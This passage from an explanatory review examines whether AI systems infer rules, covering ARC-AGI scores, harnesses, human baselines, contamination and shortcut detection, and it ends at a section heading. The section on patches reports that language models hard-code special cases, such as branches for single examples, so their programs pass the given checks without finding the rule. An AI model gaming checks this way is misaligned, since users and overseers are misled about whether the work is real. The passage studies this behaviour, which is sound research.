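Li and colleagues' network wrote each program independently, so a nearly correct program did not help it write the next one. Greenblatt had used a similar method with OpenAI's GPT-4o, sampling many Python programs per puzzle and keeping the ones that fitted. In 2025 more developers began to have models revise their failed attempts. ARC Prize (2025) called this a *refinement loop*, in which a system repeatedly revises a program using feedback about what went wrong. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), describes the emergence of these loops as the defining theme of the 2025 contest.

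The programs can be written in English instead of code. Jeremy Berman's entry evolved English instructions, while Eric Pang's evolved Python programs and built a library of reusable functions. A third system, SOAR, trained its language model on the record of its own searches. The company Poetiq ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

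CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in the 2025 contest, searches without writing programs. For each puzzle, it trains a new, tiny network of 76,000 randomly set weights on that puzzle alone, looking for weights that describe the puzzle as briefly as possible. With no prior training, it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. The method keeps the preference for short descriptions but gradually adjusts weights instead of testing separate candidates, so the line between searching for a rule and training a network is not sharp.

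Commercial models also began to do something like refinement in the text they write before answering. ARC Prize quotes one that considered whether "each input row is being duplicated three times in the output" and then how that fitted the rest of the puzzle. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short pieces of text) for this reasoning, while Deep Think, a more thorough version of the system, used 138,000. ARC Prize expected developers to build refinement into their own products, where users would no longer see it as a separate step.

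Shortly before this, models had been bad at testing their own ideas. In a small pilot experiment around the start of 2025, researchers tested eleven language models on ten hidden rules, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". For each rule, a model saw three lists of whole numbers that followed it. The model could then propose five more lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and learned each time which ones fitted. The models found 11% of the rules on average, and the best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four.

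About a quarter of the attempts failed because the model did not reply in the required format. In the others, the main problem was that models, like Wason's participants, proposed examples that their rule already allowed. Some models also kept a rule that a list had contradicted and added an exception to it. Ten rules and one attempt at each are too few to show much about the differences between models, but the models clearly did poorly overall.

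### Programs that model a game

The games in ARC-AGI-3 require this kind of testing because the player has to choose what to try. The score compares how many actions a system takes with how many a person needs when playing the game for the first time.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built Schema, a *harness* (the software around a model that supplies its input, memory and tools). With Schema, the model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and what properties they have, then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them. Schema checks this program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and the model revises it when a prediction fails. Once the program predicts well, the model can test plans in it before acting, which saves actions in the game.

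Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude models and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing either company's model weights. If a game scored below 80, Schema reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Other harnesses, such as Tycho, OPINE-World and *Kepler* (2026), also rely on explicit models of the game.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used the same approach on both tests, with an open model and no internet access. For ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles, several copies of the model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3's games, the model tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts, because a long game produces more text than it can take in at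 once. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including how the model was trained and how it was made to run on modest hardware, so we can't tell from the scores how much search contributed.

Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, but does not describe Chen's method, so the win can't be counted for or against the search view on that account alone. The paper that won the contest's paper prize, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, is a clearer case of a network working with explicit records. Its method gives a model a complete history of its observations and actions and lets it search that history with code.

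### Search without a network

If rules come mostly from search, then search should find some of them without a neural network. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested this with AlexNot, which evolves a population of programs using hand-written detectors for patterns that nearly all people notice, such as movement and sameness.

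AlexNot prefers the programs that best compress the examples, and it judges them on both error and complexity. The usual way to combine the two is to measure both in bits:

total = L(h) + L(X | h)

Here L(h) is the length of program h, and L(X | h) is the length of the corrections needed to turn its output into the actual examples X. If a program's prior is proportional to 2^−L(h) and L(X | h) equals −log₂ P(X | h), the program with the smallest L(h) + L(X | h) also has the highest posterior probability.

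The Look-and-Say sequence shows why both parts are needed. Spelling out a digit takes about 3.3 bits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Look-and-Say program takes 60 bits and a program that counts the total of each digit takes 50. The counting program is shorter, but its output needs corrections from the fifth term on.

| Bits needed to describe | First 5 terms | First 6 terms | First 11 terms |
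|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the digits | 50 | 70 | 329 |
| Counting totals, plus corrections | 70 | 90 | 349 |
| Look-and-Say | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With five terms, listing the digits gives the shortest description, so a learner using this score would have no reason yet to believe in a rule. With six terms, the Look-and-Say rule gives the shortest description, and its advantage grows with more terms. People often see the rule sooner, which under this score means that their own language describes it in fewer than 60 bits.

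AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. This is close to the third-placed score in the 2025 contest, though that was on hidden puzzles. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 with 24%, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Like Li and colleagues' result, this suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles. Case and Danger do not want the field to go back to systems without networks. AlexNot also depends on human knowledge, which its builders used to write its detectors, in place of what a network learns from training.

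### Whose rule is it?

In Schema, the weights stay fixed during a game, and the rule is stored in a program outside the network. Researchers disagree about whether the network has learned the rule in such cases or the success is due to the harness.

One argument for the network is that it wrote the program, and the computer only ran it. A person who needs pencil and paper to work out the twelfth term of Look-and-Say still knows the rule. A harness with poor memory may also hide what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol playing with two settings enabled, one that let it keep its earlier reasoning and one that condensed the record as it grew. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, it solved all six levels. Neither setting gives the model any information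 about the game, so the ability to find the game's rules must have come from the model.

That argument is weaker for harnesses that prescribe a method. Schema's designers gave the model a good procedure for finding rules, which was to identify objects first, write the mechanism as code, test it and only then plan. ARC Prize described the refinement harnesses of 2025 as specific to their domains, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports one observer's objection that Poetiq's method might not transfer beyond ARC-AGI. Poetiq replied to a related worry by pointing out that it had not specially trained the model. That addresses the concern that the model had practised for the test, but not the concern that its instructions were written for the test.

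Testing candidate rules against the examples also helps find the right one. The contributions of the network and the testing can be roughly measured by how much each narrows the search. If a rule takes 60 bits to write down, blind guessing would need about 2⁶⁰ attempts, or roughly a billion billion. A network that proposes the right rule once in a thousand attempts has supplied about 50 of the 60 bits, and testing has supplied the other 10. If the network needs a million attempts, the split is 40 to 20. By this measure the network usually contributes most, but part of its contribution may come from whoever wrote its instructions, because good instructions also raise its success rate. Running the same model with and without the instructions would show how much.

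Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably say that the files and the programming language are the symbol system, and the network only uses it. That may be correct as a description, but it leaves open whether the network can use the rule without help. To test this, one could let a model discover a new rule with all its tools, then remove the tools, leave it the program as text, and ask it for the next few terms. A model that can get from 312211 to 13112221 in Look-and-Say without tools, but makes a mistake on a 26-digit term, is doing about as well as most people would.

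## Whether models match people on puzzles they have not seen

The three views predict different results on puzzles whose rules a model has never seen. If networks only fit patterns, models should do much worse than people. If networks can learn to infer rules, or can guide a search for them, models could catch up. By December 2026, AI systems had scored higher than the average person on all three versions of ARC-AGI. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the pattern-fitting view, if the human scores are reliable and the puzzles were new to the models.

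### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-2

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle whose input grid contains a framed rectangle with holes and coloured objects that match the holes in shape but not size. From a few finished examples, the solver has to work out that the answer is the framed area alone, with every object resized and placed in the hole of the same shape. The solver then has two tries to draw the answer for a new grid.

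Many puzzles in the first version of the test needed only one idea, such as "objects fall down". Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 combine several ideas, or apply one idea repeatedly, with each step depending on the last. In one such puzzle, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position determines where the next one goes.

### Whose score counts as human

ARC Prize's leaderboard has listed people at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the two figures measure different things, so the slightly higher score does not show that ARC-AGI-2 is easier.

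The 98% is the score of one of two people who tried the 100 hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The other scored 97%, and between them they solved every puzzle. They may not be typical. LeGris and Vong (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people, who averaged 64.2% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 76% on the training puzzles. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle, and at least one of them solved it for 99% of the puzzles.

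The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is a group figure of this kind. ARC Prize tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions and kept only the puzzles that two or more of them had solved at least in part. According to the LessWrong post, nine or ten people tried each puzzle in one of the hidden sets and an average of about 4.8 solved it, which puts the average person at 53% or a little lower. Chollet and colleagues matched average human accuracy across the hidden sets to within one percentage point, so a figure near 53% should apply to the contest's set too. Their paper also reports an average of 75%, but that appears to include the easier training puzzles.

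ARC Prize's rule for keeping a puzzle guarantees only that a few people can solve it. If one person in nine could solve a puzzle, a group of nine testers would still include at least two solvers about 26% of the time, so some very hard puzzles probably got through. The pay may also have lowered scores. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved puzzle on top of a fixed fee, so it made sense to skip difficult puzzles. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes. A motivated person with more time would probably score above 53%, though nobody knows by how much.

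### Rules found by acting

ARC-AGI-3 gives no examples. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game doesn't explain the goal or what the keys do. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

In ARC-AGI-3, the player chooses what to try, as in Wason's task, and may see dozens of screens before understanding a game. A high score is good evidence that a system can discover unstated rules, but only indirect evidence that it can learn a rule from five given examples. ARC-AGI-2 still tests that more directly.

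*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the test, gives the score for a level as

score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize caps the bonus for beating the baseline, gives later levels more weight, and stops a system that has used five times the human median, at which point the level could have earned only 4% anyway.

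The baseline h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. ARC Prize collected these figures by paying members of the public (486 by one count, 458 by another) to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it.

Adding up the results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. In one game everyone reached the end, while in another only 2 of 14 people did. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average tester would score 48% on these games.

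In *momom2's Shortform*, forum user momom2 objects that ARC Prize chose its measure to guarantee high human scores. The objection is fair as a criticism of the slogan that people score 100%. A score of 100% means completing every level at the pace of a typical successful player, which most testers did not do. A system that reaches 100% has therefore done considerably better than the average person.

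| Test | People tested | Average person | Group figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1,729 | 64% (public evaluation puzzles) | 99% of puzzles solved by at least one of about ten people |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407, in person | about 53% (hidden puzzles) | every puzzle solved at least in part by two or more people |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486, in person | about 48% (public games) | every game finished by two or more people |

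### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%, although language models had grown more than 10,000 times larger. The best eligible entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5%. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000. Both scores were above the 64% average that LeGris and Vong measured for people, though on different puzzles, and below the scores of the two original testers.

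In May 2025 the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3%. The winner of the contest that ended that November scored 24% on the private set, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle according to ARC Prize. Commercial models improved faster. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% and Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle, less than the $5 that human testers earned for solving one. ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the private set and that three other teams passed 85%.

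That is far above the average tester's score of 53%. The contest entries also ran offline with limited computing power, so their developers never saw the private puzzles and could not have used a large commercial model.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even more quickly. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the model, one with ARC Prize's standard harness and one with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The December figures in the table come from Faisal.

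| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the Provider Adapter runs, because a system that beat the baseline on so many levels would score well above 62.7%. The 62.7% score could come from a system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that played most games at human speed and failed completely at others.

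Despite its advantage in actions, Astra cost more per game than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human testers received between $115 and $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, or less than $21 per game.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, which runs on a separate private set of games, with a score of 72.56%. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, the hidden games are significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI. The average tester scored about 48% on the public games, so Tufa Labs' score is probably well above what the average tester would get on the hidden ones.

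### What the harness changes

In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model receives the current screen, replies with an action, and can add notes to its reply to read on the next turn. According to OpenAI's July description, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out much of the game again before each move.

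Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%. More reasoning before each move helps when the model has forgotten how the game works, but makes little difference when it remembers. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably comes from having a better record of the game.

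The adapter score better measures whether a model can discover a rule. A human player remembers what they were thinking one move ago, and a test that erases this memory mostly measures how well the player takes notes. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies, since every model gets the same interface. It also measures whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which is a different skill from finding the rule.

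Comparisons are misleading when they mix scores obtained under different conditions. Constantin points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score is from the easier public games, while Opus 5's, about four times the previous record of 7.8%, is apparently from the hidden ones. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts that letting companies choose their settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks it tolerable if they report the settings and the cost.

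Constantin's title overstates the harness's role. Sol had nearly the same help (retained reasoning and a condensed record) and scored 38.3% on the easier games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones. The harness allowed Astra to show an ability that Sol mostly lacked.

Some evidence suggests that a harness written for the test may not transfer. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

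### Practice and contamination

A model may recall the Look-and-Say sequence from memory, so one check is to change the rule slightly. Writing each digit before its count, instead of after it, gives 1, 11, 12, 1121, 122111, and the next term is 112213. A model reciting the familiar sequence would tend to get this term wrong. But this variant has probably appeared online too, so a proper test needs new rules that their designers keep secret.

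ARC Prize keeps two kinds of hidden set. It tests commercial models on a *semi-private* set, whose puzzles have to pass through the model provider's servers and could in principle leak. It reserves the private set for the contest, where entries run without an internet connection. But the first four ARC-AGI-1 contests all used the same 100 private puzzles and gave entrants about 10,000 scores in total. Each score revealed a little about the hidden puzzles, since an entrant could see which changes to a program helped.

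There is also evidence that at least one model had been trained on material about this type of puzzle. Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, while ARC's website shows each digit in a particular colour. In 2025 ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model's reasoning correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The *ARC-AGI-3* report takes this as a strong sign that the model's training had included plenty of ARC material.

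This is much weaker than evidence that the model had seen the answers. The colour code has been public for years in research papers and code, and a model could learn it without memorising a single puzzle. This does show that the model recognised the type of puzzle, so its developers may have trained it on similar ones. The report describes how they could do this. A model invents and solves new puzzles of the same kind, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few hidden ones would be entirely unlike anything in training. ARC Prize believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

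A hidden set protects against recalled answers but not against this kind of practice. A score of 91.25% on secret puzzles is still impressive evidence that networks can find new rules, because the model has to find each puzzle's rule from its examples. The score is less informative about how a model would handle a kind of puzzle that nobody had prepared it for.

To address this, ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 and made the hidden ones deliberately unlike them. The designers also compared the programs that would solve the games. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This test uses the same preference for short descriptions as a program-induction learner and applies it to finding puzzles that share a rule.

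Companies could still train models on invented games in the same style, and outsiders cannot check training data that a company keeps private. The best evidence comes from models that developers finished before a test appeared. On ARC-AGI-3, those models scored 0.5% or less. The standard harness partly explains these low scores, but even a threefold increase, like the one OpenAI achieved for Sol, would have left them below 2%. So whatever produced Astra's score happened mostly in the following six months. The cause could be a general improvement in reasoning, practice on similar games or both. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and existing models' scores on it will help distinguish these explanations.

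### Rules outside ARC

People see the grid puzzles as pictures, while most models receive them as digits. Beger and colleagues compared people with several reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles grouped by concept. When the puzzles were written out as text, the models came close to human accuracy and sometimes exceeded it. With images, they did much worse, and o3 scored 29%. Text is the fairer format for a model that learned mainly from text, but it lets such a model pass the test without being able to see the pattern as a person does.

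Outside grid puzzles, the published comparisons of people and models on identical rules use models that are now old, such as OpenAI's Codex in Rule and colleagues' study of list rules. The 2025 pilot that asked language models to find ten hidden rules had no human group. OpenAI cites a more recent success outside ARC, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But each card's effect is written on it, so a player has much less to discover than in ARC-AGI-3.

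The list rules would be the easiest comparison to update because a model can follow the participants' procedure in plain text, without pictures or controls. The original 100 rules are public, so an update would need new rules of similar difficulty and a new group of people to try them.

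## Whether the model found the intended rule or a shortcut

ARC-AGI scores only the answer grid, so even a score of 91% on secret puzzles doesn't show that the system found the rules the designers intended. Some of its answers may come from *shortcuts*, rules that fit the given examples for the wrong reason and fail on other cases. Researchers try to detect shortcuts by changing a puzzle in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who has the rule, and by asking the solver what its rule was.

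### Six tests on one sequence

Look-and-Say is a good task for these tests because its rival rules are easy to write down. Three described earlier are memorising a table of nine entries, counting each digit's total occurrences, and writing run counts in base three. A few inputs from outside the sequence can distinguish learners that use these different rules.

| Input | Look-and-Say | Nine memorised entries | Each digit's total | Counts in base three |
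|---|---|---|---|---|
| 446988 | 24161928 | no answer | 24161928 | 24161928 |
| 446944 | 24161924 | no answer | 441619 | 24161924 |
| 1111 | 41 | 3111 | 41 | 111 |
| aab | 2a1b | no answer | 2a1b | 2a1b |

A learner that has only memorised entries will fail on new digits, as in Zadrozny's 446988. But a learner that counts each digit's total will still pass, because no digit in that string reappears after a different one. Changing the last two digits to 4s, which gives 446944, would make that learner fail too.

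Runs of four or more never occur in the sequence, so a learner trained only on its terms has had no examples of them. Given 1111, the memoriser would probably split it into 111 and 1, and the base-three counter would write 111. Runs of ten or more make a poor test because the rule then has two reasonable interpretations.

Replacing digits with letters tests whether the solver can count anything, including symbols it has never had to count before. Another version replaces the counts with letters too. With q for 1 and m for 2, the sequence begins q, qq, mq, qmqq, qqqmmq. The rule is unchanged, but reading the terms aloud no longer helps, and most people would probably find the puzzle much harder, so a model's failure on it would be little evidence of a shortcut. Tests of this kind need a human control group to show that the change doesn't hinder someone who knows the rule.

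Errors on much longer inputs are hard to interpret because even a solver that knows the rule can slip, but their pattern helps. If such a solver misreads each run with probability e, it will get a string of n runs right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, accuracy declines gradually, from 90% for ten runs to 37% for a hundred. A solver whose method works only up to a certain length should instead fail abruptly beyond that length.

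*An altered rule* shows when a solver is recalling the familiar rule, as with the variant that puts each digit before its count. Another variant adds one to every count, so a single 1 becomes 21. The sequence then runs 1, 21, 2221, 4221, and the next term is 243221. A solver who applies the familiar rule instead will write 142211.

Asking a model to state its rule in words can distinguish between rules that produce the same sequence. But a model could recite the well-known description of Look-and-Say without being able to use it, so this test is more informative when the rule is new.

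The altered-rule test became popular after *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) applied it to a range of familiar tasks, calling the altered versions *counterfactual tasks*. One was arithmetic in base nine, where 5 + 7 is 13. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in base nine as in base ten, while a model with habits tied to base ten should do worse. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but worse than on the originals. That suggests a mixture of general skill and habit, which testing only one version would not have shown.

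### The letter-string dispute

The longest argument over altered rules concerns letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised. If abcd becomes abce, for example, most people say that ijkl becomes ijkm. The solver has only one example of the rule, which is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with people on these and other analogy problems. Their letter strings used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter, fixing a letter that was out of place, and sorting. In harder versions, the string to be changed also looked different from the example, for instance by running backwards or doubling every letter. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded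 that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

The alphabet is one of the most common sequences in text, so a model might solve problems based on it without learning the intended rule. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore scrambled it. Their prompt told the solver to use a fictional alphabet beginning x, y, l, k, w, b, f, and in some problems the letters moved by two places instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse on these problems.

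Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the largest version of the test. They made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others from non-letter symbols. They gave 14 problems each to 263 people and the same kinds of problem to three OpenAI models. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar and did worst with symbols. On harder problems the gap narrowed because people struggled too. With one additional change to the string, people got 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%.

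Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of digits. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on the accuracy of people or models. But when the empty cell could be anywhere in the grid instead of always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, even though it could correctly identify where the empty cell was. People's accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. It is hard to predict which changes will lower a model's accuracy, so passing one of the six tests above is weak evidence that it would pass the others.

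Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's work. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces a model to work out each letter's position in a list, and that language models of the time counted badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code on Hodel and West's alphabet, and compared it with about a hundred people at each step size. Without code, GPT-4 did worse than people. With code, its performance was not statistically significantly different from theirs. GPT-4 used code only to look up the letters' positions, which it had not been told to do.

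The counting explanation is probably partly right. On ten problems that involved extending a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 found the step with code only once, and it got only that problem right. But Webb and colleagues also let the version with code reason in text before answering, while they told the plain GPT-4 to answer with no explanation. Reasoning in text could have helped by itself. Counting explains less of Lewis and Mitchell's result, because their simplest problems mostly required finding the neighbouring letter, which the models could usually do when asked directly.

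The reply's error analysis is more informative about shortcuts. GPT-4 with code got 50 of 120 problems wrong, and in 23 of those it had followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one problem, xklyw became xylkw. The intended rule was to sort the letters into the order of the fictional alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For hrqaj, sorting gives jrqah and swapping gives haqrj, and only jrqah counted as correct.

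The example doesn't rule out swapping, just as 1, 11, 21 doesn't rule out 31 as the next number. Webb and colleagues classified 46% of GPT-4's errors and 39% of those made by Lewis and Mitchell's human participants as following a valid alternative rule. Lewis and Mitchell note that the "correct" answers rest on the intuitions of the people who designed the problems. A low score on problems with a single example can therefore reflect a solver's unusual prior rather than bad reasoning.

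Long, Xu and Parhi gave the same scrambled-alphabet test to five newer models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), with 600 problems at each step size.

| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| People, from Webb and colleagues' study | | 51.5% |
| GPT-4 with code (2024) | 67% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
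| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |

GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, got at least 93% on every kind of problem, so any bias toward the ordinary alphabet barely lowers its scores here. Lewis and Mitchell's finding therefore no longer holds for the best systems on this test, but the spread of scores in the table shows that this isn't true of language models in general.

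Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet, and the problems have been public for more than two years, so the models may have been trained on them. They also didn't test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so we can't tell how much the scrambling lowered each model's accuracy. Their weaker models did worst at repairing a sequence with steps of two, where Qwen3.8-27B got 3% and GLM-5.3 got 7%. In Webb and colleagues' study, GPT-4 with code got all ten such problems wrong, each time by following a valid alternative rule. Some of the newer models' errors may also follow valid alternative rules, but we can't tell from accuracy figures alone.

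### Grading the rule as well as the answer

A model can also get the right answer from a poor rule. Beger and colleagues looked for such cases in ConceptARC's 480 puzzles. They asked three models for the rule along with the answer grid, then graded each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or inconsistent with them. They graded human-written rules from an earlier study the same way.

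In one puzzle the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. One person described the rule in almost those words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two in the list. This happened to work on all the examples but failed on the test grid. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

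| Model | Right answers, puzzles as text | Share of these with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right answers, puzzles as images | Intended rule, puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% | 7% | 14% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% right, and only about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. On text, o3 matched people's accuracy but used the intended rule less often, so its accuracy overstates how well it understood the puzzles. On images, all three models understood more puzzles than they solved, partly because they often got the size of the grid wrong, so accuracy understates their understanding.

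The contrast with people is less certain than it appears from these figures. For about 19% of people's right answers, the stated rule was missing or too unclear to grade. If all of these answers relied on unintended rules, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true share could be well above 7%. People also never saw the puzzles as numbers. They might be tempted to sort the colours if they received them as the digits 0 to 9, but nobody has tested this.

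Grading also depends on judgment. Four annotators who graded the same 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time. A model's rule for a puzzle can also change between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, the overall proportions hardly changed, but a model's rule earned the same grade on all three runs only a little over half the time. They graded only models from 2024 and 2025.

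Mondorf and colleagues made a larger set of new puzzles based on the same sixteen concepts and found that accuracy varied widely by concept. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 83% of test grids right on "centre", 36% on "same or different" and 33% on counting. Look-and-Say requires both judging sameness and counting. However, the new puzzles show counts as coloured stripes drawn over the grid, which may make counting unusually awkward.

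### Patches in programs

When a model writes its rule as a program, a reader can sometimes see the shortcut in the code. The program that counts each digit's total fails only on the last of the four examples. A programmer could add a line that returns 111221 when the input is 1211, instead of restarting the count whenever the digit changes. The patched program reproduces all four examples but turns 111221 into 4122 instead of 312211.

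In *Think Through a Bottleneck*, Huan Zhu describes language models patching their code on few-shot puzzles, for instance by adding branches that apply only at particular coordinates or to a single example. Zhu attributes this to the model having the examples, its failed code and the error messages in view at once, which makes editing the code easier than rethinking the rule.

Zhu's remedy, Hourglass, splits the work into separate calls to the same model. One call describes how to break a grid into parts, another derives the rule from that description, and a third writes the program. If the program fails on an example, another call revises the rule and writes a new program from scratch. Every call receives the examples, but working notes and earlier failures don't carry over. On the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 61% in a single run with Hourglass and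 52% with an ordinary loop in which it revised its own code. With up to five runs per puzzle, the scores were 77% and 63%. Hourglass raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 8 points with one run and 10 with up to five.

We would expect these gains if patches had been causing failures. But Zhu didn't count the patches, and Hourglass used two to three times as much text as the ordinary loop, which could account for some of the improvement. Zhu's variations on the method are better evidence. When the ordinary loop had to write out its rule in Hourglass's format but still did everything in one conversation, GPT-5.5's single-run score fell from 52% to 42% and Gemini's from 54% to 32%. When Hourglass hid the written rule from the call that made revisions, GPT-5.5 lost only two or three points. So writing the rule down did not prevent shortcuts by itself, and keeping the stages apart seems to have mattered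 more.

### Rules with no examples at all

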